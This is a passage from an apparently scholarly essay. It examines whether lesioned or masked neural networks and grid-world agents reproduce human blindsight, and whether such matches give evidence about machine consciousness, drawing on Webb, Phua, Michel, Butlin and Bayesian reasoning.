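Webb and colleagues also analysed what undamaged networks had learned, and found that choices and confidence depended on much the same information. Two dimensions accounted for over 97% of the variation in the list of 100 numbers. The first predicted the network's choice almost perfectly. The second predicted its confidence and was roughly the absolute value of the first, so confidence reflected how far the evidence lay from the boundary between the two digits.

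Suppose v is the evidence, with positive values favouring "9" and negative values favouring "3". The choice depends only on the sign of v. Confidence depends on two units, one that responds when v is above 1 and one that responds when v is below −1:

confidence = max(0, v − 1) + max(0, −v − 1)

On three trials, v is 3, −2.5 and 0.4. The first two choices are correct, with confidence 2 and 1.5, and the third is wrong, with confidence 0. After the lesion, v is 0.03, −0.025 and 0.004. The network makes the same three choices because v keeps its sign, but confidence is 0 on every trial because v is too small to activate either confidence unit.

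The trained networks are more complicated than this example and may not fail in the same way. But the example does show that a weaker signal alone does not explain the result. If confidence were just the size of v, multiplying everything by 0.01 would leave the order of the trials unchanged, and confidence would still separate right answers from wrong ones. It stops doing so only if the network has learned a response with a threshold or bend and the lesion moves the signal out of that range.

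The low confidence is probably also due to training, in which the networks learned to base confidence on whatever predicted accuracy. In a separate ten-digit test, the researchers compared faint digits in weak noise with clearer digits in strong noise. They chose the settings so that networks were right about 55% of the time on both, but confidence was 0.05 higher for the clearer digits on a scale from 0 to 1. People have a similar bias. When training varied only contrast, the difference grew to 0.27, and when it varied only noise, confidence was higher for the fainter digits.

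In the blindsight simulation, contrast varied tenfold during training while the noise setting varied only from 3 to 4, so contrast predicted accuracy well. A first layer at 1% of its normal activity may send the later layers a signal like the one an extremely faint image produces, and they would then respond with low confidence. One could test this explanation by lesioning networks trained at a single contrast, which should lose less confidence if it is right.

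#### Different damage, different effects

Unlike weakening the first layer, adding random noise to it lowered d′ but raised confidence, as a magnetic pulse to V1 did in an experiment with people. In the toy example, noise can push v beyond 1 or −1 by chance and give a wrong answer high confidence, which may explain this effect. Knowing that V1 is damaged is therefore not enough to predict how confidence will change.

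Noise in the penultimate layer, whose 100 numbers feed both outputs, reduced meta-d′ more than d′. This matched the result of an experiment in which researchers stimulated people's prefrontal cortex. But when Webb and colleagues simulated a lesion to this layer, they found no selective loss of confidence. In people, damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex can impair confidence judgements about perception without lowering accuracy, an effect the model did not reproduce.

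The researchers suggest that this is because units for choices and confidence are mixed in the penultimate layer, and nothing during training encourages units with similar functions to cluster as they do in the brain. The networks also lack recurrence, feedback and input from other senses. The failure of the penultimate-layer lesion to spare choices while ruining confidence makes the first-layer result more credible as an emergent effect, because a design that guaranteed this pattern for any lesion should have produced it in both layers.

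#### How much the design still contributed

The dissociation is less directly built in than one produced by cutting the input to a confidence output, because the lesion is upstream of both outputs and so damages the signal they share. Only the last step has a connection that serves confidence alone, so a reader couldn't predict from the diagram that d′ will survive while meta-d′ vanishes.

However, the researchers chose the lesion size, the digits and the noise. They used noise settings of 3 to 4 in this simulation and 1 to 2 in most of their digit experiments. They also report that the model can produce a meta-d′ that is reduced but above zero, which is closer to GY's betting. This flexibility helps the model fit different patients, but it also makes a match with any one patient weaker evidence for the model. A stronger test would be to set the lesion to match one patient's d′ and then predict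 that patient's meta-d′.

The remaining 1% of activity also takes an unrealistic route. In the brain, signals can bypass V1 and enter later areas such as MT directly, but in the network all signals have to pass through the damaged layer. A second pathway that skips the first layer would imitate the brain better, and researchers could then destroy the first layer completely.

Another difference is that GY had time to adjust after his damage, while the network's confidence output could not adjust to a weaker signal because the researchers froze the weights. In the toy example, lowering the two thresholds from 1 to 0.01 would completely restore the separation between right and wrong answers. If a damaged network recovered its metacognitive sensitivity after a few rounds of training with feedback on its answers, it would be a poor model of GY, who still bet less well in his blind field after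 years of experiments. If recovery were difficult, the lesion must have destroyed information that is necessary for confidence but not for choices. Retraining only the confidence output would distinguish these possibilities.

### Removing a self-model

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, tested agents (networks that choose a series of actions) that had a separate pathway for confidence. In a simple grid world, an agent went to a location where it received a noisy cue of one of two types, then had to go to the response zone for that type. On half of the trials, it also output a confidence value between 0 and 1. A value above 0.5 counted as a bet, which gained a point if the answer was right and lost one if it was wrong. A lower value meant opting out, with no gain or loss.

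The agent's design draws on two theories of consciousness. A convolutional encoder feeds a recurrent layer of 64 units, which writes to a four-slot workspace modelled on global workspace theory. The action output reads the workspace. A separate self-model, inspired by higher-order theories, receives 89 numbers describing the recurrent layer, the workspace, the scores for the seven possible actions, and the agent's uncertainty, but no direct input from the grid. It produces a list of 64 numbers, z, and the confidence output reads only z.

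Phua trained the agents to imitate a program that knew the rules and the right answers, using 4,000 episodes of up to 32 steps. The confidence output learned to predict whether the agent's own intended answer was correct. After training, Phua replaced z with zeros and left the rest of the agent unchanged. The results are averages over 20 agents with different random starting weights:

| | Intact | Self-model removed |
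|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.92 | 0.50 |

Phua calls this a synthetic analogue of blindsight and considers it consistent with higher-order theories, while stating that the agents are not conscious.

#### Why the score had to be 0.50

The second row follows from the wiring. In a simple form, the confidence output calculates

c = σ(w·z + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If z is all zeros, w·z is 0 on every trial and c is always σ(b). For example, with b at 0.16, c is always 0.54, which is about the value that Phua found in the damaged agents.

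If confidence never changes, it is tied in every comparison between a correct and a wrong answer, so the type-2 AUROC is exactly 0.5, whatever the agent has learned. Phua also replaced z with random or shuffled values, which again brought the score to about 0.5. This also follows from the manipulation, because such values contain no information about the current trial.

The diagram explains the preserved accuracy just as well. The action output takes its input from the workspace, not z, so zeroing z can't remove anything it uses. Phua chose this arrangement so that the lesion would spare the agent's answers. In another experiment, the standard version of the agent also used z to choose its actions, so the same lesion would have removed the input to both outputs.

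Phua's lesion therefore does not show that confidence judgements need a self-model. One test would be to train the confidence output with access to both the workspace and z, then remove z. If confidence still separated right from wrong answers, the self-model would be dispensable. Webb's undamaged networks suggest that it may be, since their confidence distinguished right from wrong answers well without a separate self-model. In one of Phua's agents whose confidence was uninformative even before the lesion, a simple classifier using the workspace did better than the self-model.

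#### What the agents did learn

Some of the experiment's results were built in, but the intact agents' score of 0.92 had to come from training. The self-model also condensed its 89 inputs into about two independent dimensions, which predicted correctness better than a standard statistical summary that kept only the directions of greatest variation. It had apparently learned which differences in its inputs mattered for accuracy.

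Phua also switched off the workspace while leaving the self-model in place. Type-2 AUROC fell to 0.49, compared with 0.86 for intact agents averaged the same way. Although the self-model received no sign of trouble, confidence became uninformative rather than high, and the agents opted out more often.

The main result is a single dissociation, although Phua describes it as a double one. Removing the self-model harmed confidence and spared accuracy. A double dissociation would also need a lesion that harms accuracy and spares confidence, and switching off the workspace did not spare confidence.

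The lesioned agents also differ from patients in how they bet. Their confidence stays at about 0.54, just above the cutoff for betting, so they should bet on nearly every trial. Most blindsight patients call their answers guesses, and even GY, who bet freely, did so on only about two thirds of trials. Betting every time would also lose the agent few points. At 88.2% accuracy it earns an average of 0.76 points per trial, while an agent that bet only on its correct answers would earn 0.88. An easier task hides how much information the confidence has lost, which would be clearer in a test with accuracy nearer 50%.

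In another experiment, Phua combined damage with masking by reducing the number of workspace slots and presenting distracting stimuli after a cue. The trace of the cue began at the same strength with two slots as with four, but disappeared sooner. This timing, too, comes mostly from a design rule rather than from training. Each new item goes into the first empty slot, or overwrites the first slot when all are full. With two slots, the cue and the first distractor fill both, so the second distractor replaces the cue. The experiment illustrates how limited storage could produce masking.

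### Comparing the simulations with patients

| | Site of the damage | Human signatures reproduced | Wired in or emergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face network (1993) | Visual units | Covert recognition without reliable naming; no measure of confidence | Emergent |
| Betting network (2010) | None; the input becomes noisier | Correct answers with poor bets | Partly wired in: betting has its own units, but its failure depends on learning |
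| Digit networks (2023) | First layer, reduced to 1% of its activity | Spared discrimination, low confidence and near-zero metacognitive sensitivity | Mostly emergent |
| Grid-world agents (2025) | Self-model, set to zero | Spared discrimination and no metacognitive sensitivity, but not rare reports of seeing | Wired in |

The digit networks come closest to blindsight. They reproduce both low confidence and poor metacognitive sensitivity, although low confidence is only a substitute for a patient's report of having seen nothing. Their deficit is also more severe than GY's, since his bets still carried some information and he bet no less often in his blind field.

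None of the four simulations tested the detection gap, because the digit networks always received a digit and the agents always had to choose between two cues. A researcher could add blank images and train an output to indicate whether a digit is present, then compare the network's sensitivity on that task with its sensitivity when choosing which of two images contains a digit. Varying the threshold for "present" from trial to trial would then test whether an unstable criterion can reproduce the size of GY's gap.

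Most patients also have an intact region in the same visual field, so researchers can compare damaged and intact vision within one person. The simulations leave out this comparison. Webb weakened the first layer everywhere and compared damaged networks with undamaged ones. Since that layer keeps a map of the image, a researcher could weaken only the left half of the map and show digits on either side. The same outputs would then have to handle normal signals from one side and weak signals from the other. The researcher could also lower the contrast on the intact side until accuracy was equal on both sides, as in the experiments with GY.

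A more detailed comparison would look at which kinds of discrimination survive. Bensemann and colleagues review patients who can judge the direction of a single moving object but not the overall direction of a group, and others who can identify a triangle but not say whether it points up or down. Some can tell colours apart in roughly the usual way but need brighter light. Bensemann and colleagues use such deficits as hints for designing better networks, but the same deficits could also be used to test damaged ones. If weakening the first layer makes every task harder by a similar amount, the network matches the patients' confidence but not their pattern of lost and spared abilities.

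### A blindsight profile without feedback

Lamme's account of blindsight relies on the loss of feedback to V1. Webb's networks had no feedback or other recurrence to lose, yet after the lesion their meta-d′ fell from about equal to d′ to near zero while they still made good choices. Weakening an early feedforward stage was enough to produce this profile, which makes it harder to explain in terms of recurrence.

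The undamaged networks were feedforward, yet they had good metacognitive sensitivity, at least for noisy digits. Neither the presence of this ability nor its loss therefore shows whether a system has recurrent connections, as one would expect from the unfolding argument.

Lamme can still argue that the intact and damaged networks both process digits unconsciously, and that in people the same loss comes from interrupted feedback. But he then needs evidence from the brain that feedback is responsible, because the behavioural profile fits a weakened forward signal equally well. V1 damage both weakens the forward signal and interrupts feedback, so studying more patients with the same behaviour won't show which one causes the loss.

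Phua's agents do not help to fill this gap. Their confidence becomes useless after the self-model is removed, even though their recurrent layer keeps working. This is not evidence that recurrence is insufficient for metacognition, because the result was guaranteed once the only input to the confidence output was zero. A feedforward layer in place of the recurrent one would have given the same result.

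Webb and colleagues suggest replacing the feedforward part of their model with a recurrent network. Researchers could then compare two lesions, one that weakens the forward signal in the first layer and one that removes only the connections returning to that layer. They could adjust both lesions until d′ was the same and then compare meta-d′. If removing the return connections lowered meta-d′ more, feedback would contribute to self-assessment in that network beyond its effect on accuracy. The comparison would need several architectures and training conditions, because Webb and colleagues found that confidence depends strongly on the range of contrast and noise in a network's training data.

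## Whether a masked or lesioned network is an unconscious condition

Webb's damaged networks usually chose the right digit, but their confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Blindsight patients behave somewhat like this, so it is tempting to say that the damage made the networks' processing unconscious. Phua does not draw this conclusion about the grid-world agents, but phrases like "synthetic blindsight" invite the inference. One can write it out as an argument:

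1. Masking a picture or damaging V1 can make a person's processing of the picture unconscious.
2. Masking or lesioning a network reproduces the difference between the person's conscious and unconscious conditions.
3. What the network reproduces is what makes one of the person's conditions conscious and the other unconscious.
4. So the masked or lesioned network is in an unconscious condition, and the intact network is its conscious counterpart.

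If a network is never conscious, even when intact, masking it only replaces one unconscious state with another. The network could still be a good model of human performance, but it would not provide the comparison between conscious and unconscious processing that makes masking useful in research on people.

### What a mask leaves behind in people

The argument's claims about humans are open to doubt. Phillips disputes that V1 damage makes vision unconscious, and masks may leave too little vision, conscious or unconscious.

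Michel (2026), in *Consciousness doesn't do that*, argues that nearly all techniques for making a stimulus invisible work by degrading the sensory signal. In the comments on *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026), Schwitzgebel's blog post about the paper, Michel compares this to asking people to close their eyes on some trials. Such an experiment would seem to show that every visual ability requires consciousness, but it would only have compared vision with no vision. Michel thinks masking by noise often produces much the same "no-vision condition".

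Some of Michel's evidence comes from instrumental learning, in which an animal repeats an action because it brings a reward. Skora and colleagues found that people did not learn this way from masked or otherwise suppressed stimuli, and concluded that such learning requires consciousness. But headless cockroaches and rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain also show instrumental learning. Monkeys with blindsight learned to look towards a hidden area using cues, apparently without knowing that the cues had appeared. Michel infers that Skora's methods left people with signals too weak to learn from, whereas V1 damage leaves a stronger signal.

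Zhaoping's observers could not have scored below chance without a visual signal, so some masks clearly leave one. An experiment therefore has to establish both that people processed the target and that they did not see it. Comparisons with networks usually establish only the first. For example, we can't tell from the participants' accuracy in Serre's experiment on how many trials they saw an animal.

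*Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from inside the human brain, describes another problem. Masking studies usually make a stimulus visible or invisible by changing the timing or duration of the mask, so a difference in brain activity could come from the display and not from consciousness. Researchers increasingly avoid this by keeping the display the same and sorting the trials by what people report.

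Researchers can't run such an experiment on a network without internal noise, because the network always gives the same answer to the same input. Adding noise would make its answers vary, but researchers would still need a measure other than accuracy to sort its trials.

### One answer where people give two

Suppose people name 95% of unmasked pictures and 60% of masked ones correctly, and report seeing 90% of the unmasked pictures but only 5% of the masked ones. A network that also scores 95% and 60% reproduces their accuracy, but nothing in it corresponds to their reports of seeing. Those reports are the reason for calling the unmasked condition conscious and the masked one unconscious in people.

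A classifier's label is its discrimination response, like a participant's choice between the "face" and "house" keys. If the label also counted as a report of having seen a face, blindsight would be impossible by definition, because every correct answer would be a report of seeing.

Researchers could add a separate output for "seen", but they would have to decide what to train it to report. It would perform yes/no detection if trained to report whether a target was present, and measure confidence if trained to report whether the label is correct, as it did for Webb and Phua. Confidence is not the same as seeing, at least in GY, who often bet on answers about stimuli he said he had not seen.

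The output could also learn from people's visibility ratings. It would then predict, perhaps very accurately, what a person would say about a picture. *Engineering Sentience* (Demin, Webb and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case with colour. A language model can correctly state that red is more like pink than blue, but to the extent that this is knowledge, it concerns how colours look to others and not how the model represents them. An output trained on human ratings would likewise match the human data because it had learned about human vision, whether or not the network saw anything.

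### The signal-strength objection

Even if a network's report of seeing is convincing, its two conditions might differ only because the signal is weaker in one of them. Michel defines signal strength as how discriminable a feature is for the observer. This differs from the physical strength of the stimulus, because attention can make a picture easier to discriminate without changing the picture itself. In experiments, d′ is a natural measure of signal strength.

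Harder tasks need stronger signals, so weakening a signal can look like the loss of a special ability. Suppose an unmasked picture produces a signal of 4 and a masked one a signal of 2. Choosing between two categories needs a signal of at least 1, and remembering the picture for ten seconds needs at least 3. Under the mask, the observer can still choose a category but cannot remember the picture. A researcher might conclude that this kind of memory requires consciousness, although the mask changed only the strength of the signal.

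In a typical trace conditioning experiment, a tone sounds, a short silence follows, and then a puff of air hits the eye. The sequence repeats until the person learns to blink at the tone. Researchers have taken this learning to require awareness of the link between tone and puff, unlike the version without a silence. But people who know about the link still fail to learn if something distracts them, and trace conditioning can occur under anaesthesia. Michel argues that distraction weakens the tone's signal, and that the silence makes the task hard enough for this loss to prevent learning.

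Thorat and Chopra face the same difficulty in trying to find what awareness adds to the use of information. If people can't use a masked stimulus for some purpose, they may have less information about it. If the stimulus does have an effect, some information survived masking, but awareness might still have added something.

Researchers can inspect the weakening in the networks. Webb weakened the first layer directly, while in BLnext and Tang's network other images interfere with the target. Each manipulation weakens the target's signal relative to everything else in the network, and would impair even a system without consciousness.

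Webb's networks lost metacognitive sensitivity as well as accuracy, but a weakened signal may explain both losses. Concluding that the damaged networks had lost consciousness would also require assuming that consciousness depends on this kind of self-assessment. Some higher-order theorists might accept that assumption, but the experiment provides no evidence for it.

A selective failure would be more informative. Demin and colleagues propose that an agent without sentience, which they define functionally, may manage some perceptual tasks but should fail specifically at those for which unconscious processing in people seems insufficient. They warn against equating consciousness with general processing capacity, since reduced activity in a comatose patient's brain, for instance, may reflect a general impairment rather than the absence of experience as such. Tang's network had only one task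 and got worse at it under a mask, so the results can't show whether its failure was selective.

#### Whether signal strength is a part of consciousness

Schwitzgebel objects that Michel is too quick to treat signal strength as separate from consciousness. Michel separates them because one can vary without the other, as seems to happen in blindsight. But height can also vary without bone length, since people are one or two centimetres taller in the morning than at night while their bones stay the same. A researcher studying whether height helps in basketball would still be wrong to hold bone length constant, because this would remove nearly all the differences in height.

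Schwitzgebel argues that, under global workspace theory, the ability to discriminate a stimulus may be part of what makes the stimulus conscious, just as bone length is part of height. Matching d′ across conditions would then remove some of the consciousness the researcher wanted to study. Using the method against workspace theory would also be circular, because the method is safe only if that theory is false.

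Michel replies that workspace theorists can't hold that discrimination requires information to enter the workspace, since that would rule out unconscious discrimination. They could say that the workspace improves discrimination, but differences that arise before information enters the workspace would still be a confound. Hakwan Lau adds that blindsight patients deny seeing things they identify correctly 80 to 90% of the time, which is not a small discrepancy like being slightly taller in the morning.

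Schwitzgebel makes a good point against treating matched performance as a neutral standard, but it doesn't make the argument about networks succeed. If signal strength is one part of consciousness, weakening the signal removes consciousness only from a system that has the other parts.

### Where the conscious condition would come from

In a human experiment, there is evidence that participants in the conscious condition consciously see the stimulus. They describe what they saw, and the experimenter knows from experience what it is like to look at an unmasked photograph. There is no comparable evidence that an intact image classifier consciously sees anything.

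The match with people can't provide this evidence, because any device that works better in one condition than in another can be paired with conscious and unconscious vision in the same way. For example, one could fog the lens of a face-detecting camera just enough for its accuracy to fall from 95% to 60%, like that of the people described earlier. One could then pair the clear lens with conscious vision and the fogged lens with unconscious vision, but only because accuracy fell in both cases.

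A theory of consciousness could provide a reason to call a masked or lesioned network unconscious. If recurrent processing theory is true and applies to computers, an intact recurrent network might be conscious of a picture, and interrupting its recurrence might make it unconscious of it. But anyone who reasons this way has assumed the theory, so they can't cite the network as evidence for it.

#### The indicators RPT-1 and RPT-2

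Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, give the most explicit version of this approach. They derive a list of indicators from several theories of consciousness and look for them in AI systems. Recurrent processing theory supplies two:

- RPT-1: the system's input modules use algorithmic recurrence.
- RPT-2: the system's input modules generate organised, integrated perceptual representations.

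Algorithmic recurrence means applying the same operation repeatedly, for example by passing information through a series of layers with identical weights. An exact unrolled copy of a recurrent network still satisfies RPT-1 because its layers have the same weights. The unfolding argument still applies to a deep feedforward network with different weights in every layer, which fails RPT-1 even if it gives the same answers as the recurrent network.

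The indicators belong to systems, but the argument about masking needs a difference between two states of one system. Most of the impairments do not change whether a network satisfies RPT-1:

| Network | Impairment | Algorithmic recurrence when intact | Algorithmic recurrence when impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLnext | Photographs follow one another quickly | Yes | Yes |
| Tang's network | A mask arrives after a few steps | Yes | Yes |
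| Webb's networks | First layer reduced to 1% | No | No |
| Any recurrent network | All recurrent connections removed | Yes | No |

BLnext and Tang's network keep applying their recurrent weights while the mask is present. Lamme would say that a mask in the brain interrupts recurrent processing of the target in particular, and one could try to define something similar for a network, even though its updates continue. Webb's networks lack the RPT-1 indicator both before and after the damage, so the theory gives no reason to call either state conscious. Only removing the recurrent connections would change a network's status under RPT-1, and none of the blindsight simulations did that.

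Whether a network satisfies RPT-2 might change from trial to trial, for example when a mask stops Tang's network from completing an object. It is unclear whether the completed pattern is organised and integrated in the relevant sense, since its features no longer encode exact positions. A very deep feedforward network can also separate an object from its background, so some of what RPT-2 describes may not need recurrence.

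If a network had both indicators, a person who takes recurrent processing theory seriously would have some reason to consider it a better candidate for consciousness than a network without them. That reason depends on computational functionalism, the assumption that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) singles out this dependence as the drawback of the indicator approach. The indicators would not justify calling the network's successful trials conscious and its masked trials unconscious.

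The same finding can also count against the theory. Bridewell and Isaac propose "refutation by implementation", which Michel discusses in *Computational Modeling and Consciousness*. They take the ability to build a theory's core principles into a computer model as evidence that the theory is incomplete. Someone who is nearly certain that small image classifiers are not conscious may well agree, and conclude from a classifier with both indicators that recurrent processing theory is incomplete.

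### Monkeys cannot report seeing either

It may seem unfair to require networks to report what they see, because researchers study visual consciousness in animals that can't. In *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*, Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid the need for a report by using a task in which people behave in opposite ways depending on whether they see a cue.

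Thirty-six people searched for a reward in one of two treasure chests on a screen. A star appeared at one chest, and the reward was always in the other. People who saw the star clearly soon learned to choose the opposite chest. When a mask followed after 17 or 33 milliseconds, they reported no awareness of the star and chose correctly less than half the time, so the star must have drawn them towards the wrong chest. Rhesus monkeys also learned the rule with visible stars, but with masked ones they chose correctly only 43.5% of the time and showed no sign of learning over hundreds of trials.

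The full paper, *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys* (2021), reports seven experiments with people and monkeys and concludes that monkeys have both unconscious processing and a functional, human-like visual awareness. The below-chance score is good evidence that the monkeys processed stars shown too briefly for them to use in learning the rule, but the case for awareness is more open to dispute.

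In the version with eye movements, visible cues lasted 250 milliseconds and invisible ones 33. Michel argues that the monkeys may have failed to learn from the brief cues because the signal was poor. People who knew the rule in advance could follow it even with 33-millisecond cues, but Michel suspects that knowing the rule made them more vigilant and so strengthened the signal. He would have been more impressed if the researchers had strengthened the invisible cue without making it visible and performance had got worse.

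In *Animal consciousness*, Hampton doubts that Ben-Haim and colleagues' result is a double dissociation. A double dissociation requires two manipulations with complementary effects on two kinds of behaviour, but they changed only the duration of the cue and used a single task. He also asks why anyone would need consciousness to look away from a star when people can learn grammar and complex motor skills unconsciously. He thinks that without a theory of what consciousness contributes, another parallel between people and monkeys won't persuade anyone who was agnostic.

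Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, goes further and calls the reasoning circular. The researchers validate the task by asking people what they saw, then infer from the monkeys' similar behaviour that the monkeys saw it too. This assumes that an animal that behaves like a person also has experiences like a person's, which was the original question. He thinks the data fit learning without awareness equally well, and that no experiment can settle the matter.

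A reader can accept the criticism for networks without being as pessimistic as Gutfreund about monkeys. A monkey's visual system resembles a person's in its anatomy and in what happens when V1 is missing, and both species inherited much of it from common ancestors. These similarities give some reason to think that monkeys see consciously, independent of the star task. An image classifier's resemblance to a brain is much weaker, and exists partly because engineers copied features of the brain.

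#### The facilitation hypothesis

In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch (2020) proposes a way to study consciousness in animals without first choosing a complete theory of it. His facilitation hypothesis is that conscious perception of a stimulus, compared with unconscious perception, facilitates a cluster of cognitive abilities in relation to that stimulus. Researchers would look for abilities linked to consciousness, find out whether they occur together, and test whether masking affects them.

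Suppose a bee can learn about a coloured light across a gap in time, combine it with a smell, and quickly change its behaviour when the light stops predicting food. If a mask took away all these abilities at once but left simpler learning intact, the bee would show the kind of pattern Birch has in mind.

The networks in the masking experiments, such as a classifier that sorts pictures into five categories, have too few abilities to show whether a cluster of them disappears together. A fairer test would use a network that uses the same picture for several purposes, such as naming it, remembering it and acting on a new rule about it. Michel's objection would still apply, because a weak signal could make all the harder tasks fail together. The researchers would have to match the difficulty of the tasks, or show that the cluster disappeared while simple discrimination stayed equally good.

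#### Evidence that counts only under a theory

One can also accept that the answer depends on the theory of consciousness and work out what follows under each theory. Chandaria and colleagues arrange theories by the level of description that each treats as decisive, from outward behaviour to the relationship between an organism and its environment. They then combine a person's confidence in each level with evidence about the system. For current large language models, their method gives probabilities of consciousness from below 1% to about 80%, depending on the assumptions. They stress that this range shows how much the assumptions matter and is not an estimate.

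A network's match with masked people usually adds little to the estimated probability that it is conscious. Suppose someone gives 20% credence to a version of recurrent processing theory under which RPT-1 and RPT-2 together suffice for consciousness, and thinks BLnext cannot be conscious if that version is false. BLnext has recurrent connections, but this person sees only a 50% chance that its representations are organised in the right way. The probability that BLnext is conscious is then 20% of 50%, or 10%. If BLnext's match with masked people raises the chance of organised representations to 60%, the total rises to 12%. The match adds two percentage points, and the other ten come from the architecture and the person's confidence in the theory.

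### How much a match should change the odds

Bayes' rule gives a more general way to calculate the effect of a match. Let H be the hypothesis that the intact network consciously sees the target and the impaired network does not, and let E be the match with human data. Then

P(H given E) = P(E given H)·P(H) / [P(E given H)·P(H) + P(E given not-H)·P(not-H)]

The following numbers are invented. Both columns start from a 1% probability that H is true.

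| | Match expected either way | Match surprising if H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the match if H is true | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the match if H is false | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Probability of H after the match | 1.06% | 9.2% |

In the left-hand column, the calculation is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.8415), and the probability barely changes. A smooth masking curve belongs in this column because any fading memory produces one, so a network without consciousness would be almost as likely to show the curve as a conscious one.

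In the right-hand column, the probability of H given the match is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0495), or about 9%, so H is still probably false. The match is less likely in this column even if H is true, but it is much stronger evidence because it is ten times as likely if H is true as if H is false. Raising the probability of H from 1% to 50% takes a ratio of 99. Two results with a ratio of 10 each would be enough if they were independent, but two results from one network seldom are.

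The same behaviour can reasonably persuade someone about a monkey and not about a network because the starting probabilities differ. A person who begins at 50% for monkeys would reach 91% with a likelihood ratio of 10. Gutfreund's view amounts to setting the ratio at 1, which would leave any starting probability unchanged.

The ratio also depends on how the network acquired its behaviour. A network trained on human responses should match them whether or not it is conscious, so the ratio stays near 1 no matter how detailed the match is. The ratio also stays near 1 if the designer built the dissociation into the network's wiring, as Phua did. Only a result that neither training nor design made likely could resemble the right-hand column.

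### Experiments that could be more informative

One improvement would be to match accuracy across conditions, as Fleming proposes for experiments with people. *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception* (2025) recommends the same for brain research, because methods that make a stimulus unconscious also alter the unconscious processing that precedes and accompanies conscious perception.

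A researcher could show a network a faint target with a late mask and a clear target with an early mask, adjusted to give the same d′, and then compare the network's confidence or its ability to use the target for a new purpose. Thorat and Chopra caution that matching performance does not make two states internally identical. But in a network, the researcher can also measure how much information about the target each layer contains, which is far harder in a person.

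A reversal would be stronger evidence against a simple explanation in terms of signal strength. If naming a hidden picture and being influenced by it both increase with the strength of the same signal, a change of mask can't raise one and lower the other. *Measuring unconscious cognition* uses this reasoning to argue that if a priming effect grows while people get worse at identifying the prime, a single source of information can't be driving both in this way.

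Tsushima and colleagues found a different kind of reversal in 2006, which Thorat and Chopra treat as one of the best cases. Participants picked out two digits from a rapid stream of letters while dots moved in the background. When 5% of the dots moved together, participants couldn't tell the direction, but the motion disrupted the digit task most. At 20%, they could tell the direction, and the motion no longer disrupted the task. When the researchers lowered the dots' contrast, more dots had to move together for people to see the direction, and the point of greatest disruption shifted too. Tsushima and colleagues suggest that the frontal cortex suppresses the motion only when it is strong enough to perceive.

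A lack of signal can't explain why 5% did more harm than 20%. But Thorat and Chopra note that stronger evidence might bring in a control process at about the point where awareness begins, without awareness doing the work. Very little machinery is needed. Let s be the strength of the motion signal and let the disturbance be

D = max(0, s − 3·max(0, s − 1))

D is 0.5 when s is 0.5, 1 when s is 1, and 0 when s is 1.5. Two feedforward units, which no one would call conscious, can compute this.

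Reversals also occur when every stimulus is visible. *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds* describes an experiment with a lightness illusion in which one patch could look lighter than another but affect people's responses as though it were darker. The patches stayed in full view until the participant responded. The reversal shows that rapid responses and conscious judgements relied on different information, but it did not require an unconscious condition.

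Researchers could bring a network closer to the right-hand column of the table by repeating Tsushima's experiment without training the network on the reversal. They would train a recurrent network to find digits among letters, with no moving dots, and then add dots at many levels of coherence. They would then freeze the network and train a separate output to measure at which levels the network could discriminate the direction of motion.

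The simplest expectation is that stronger motion distracts the network more. It would be surprising if motion just below the network's threshold distracted it most, and more surprising if the most distracting strength shifted with the threshold when the dots became fainter. The researchers could then match accuracy on the motion task across conditions and test whether the network's ability to ignore the dots still differed.

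Even this result might soon become weaker evidence of consciousness. The researchers could lesion the network unit by unit and might find that a small circuit like the one in the formula caused the reversal. If ordinary training often produced such circuits, the probability of the match without consciousness would be much higher than 0.05. A functionalist could reply that a more elaborate version of the circuit makes people conscious of the dots. Researchers would first have to find that version in the human brain and test whether people still see the dots when it stops working.
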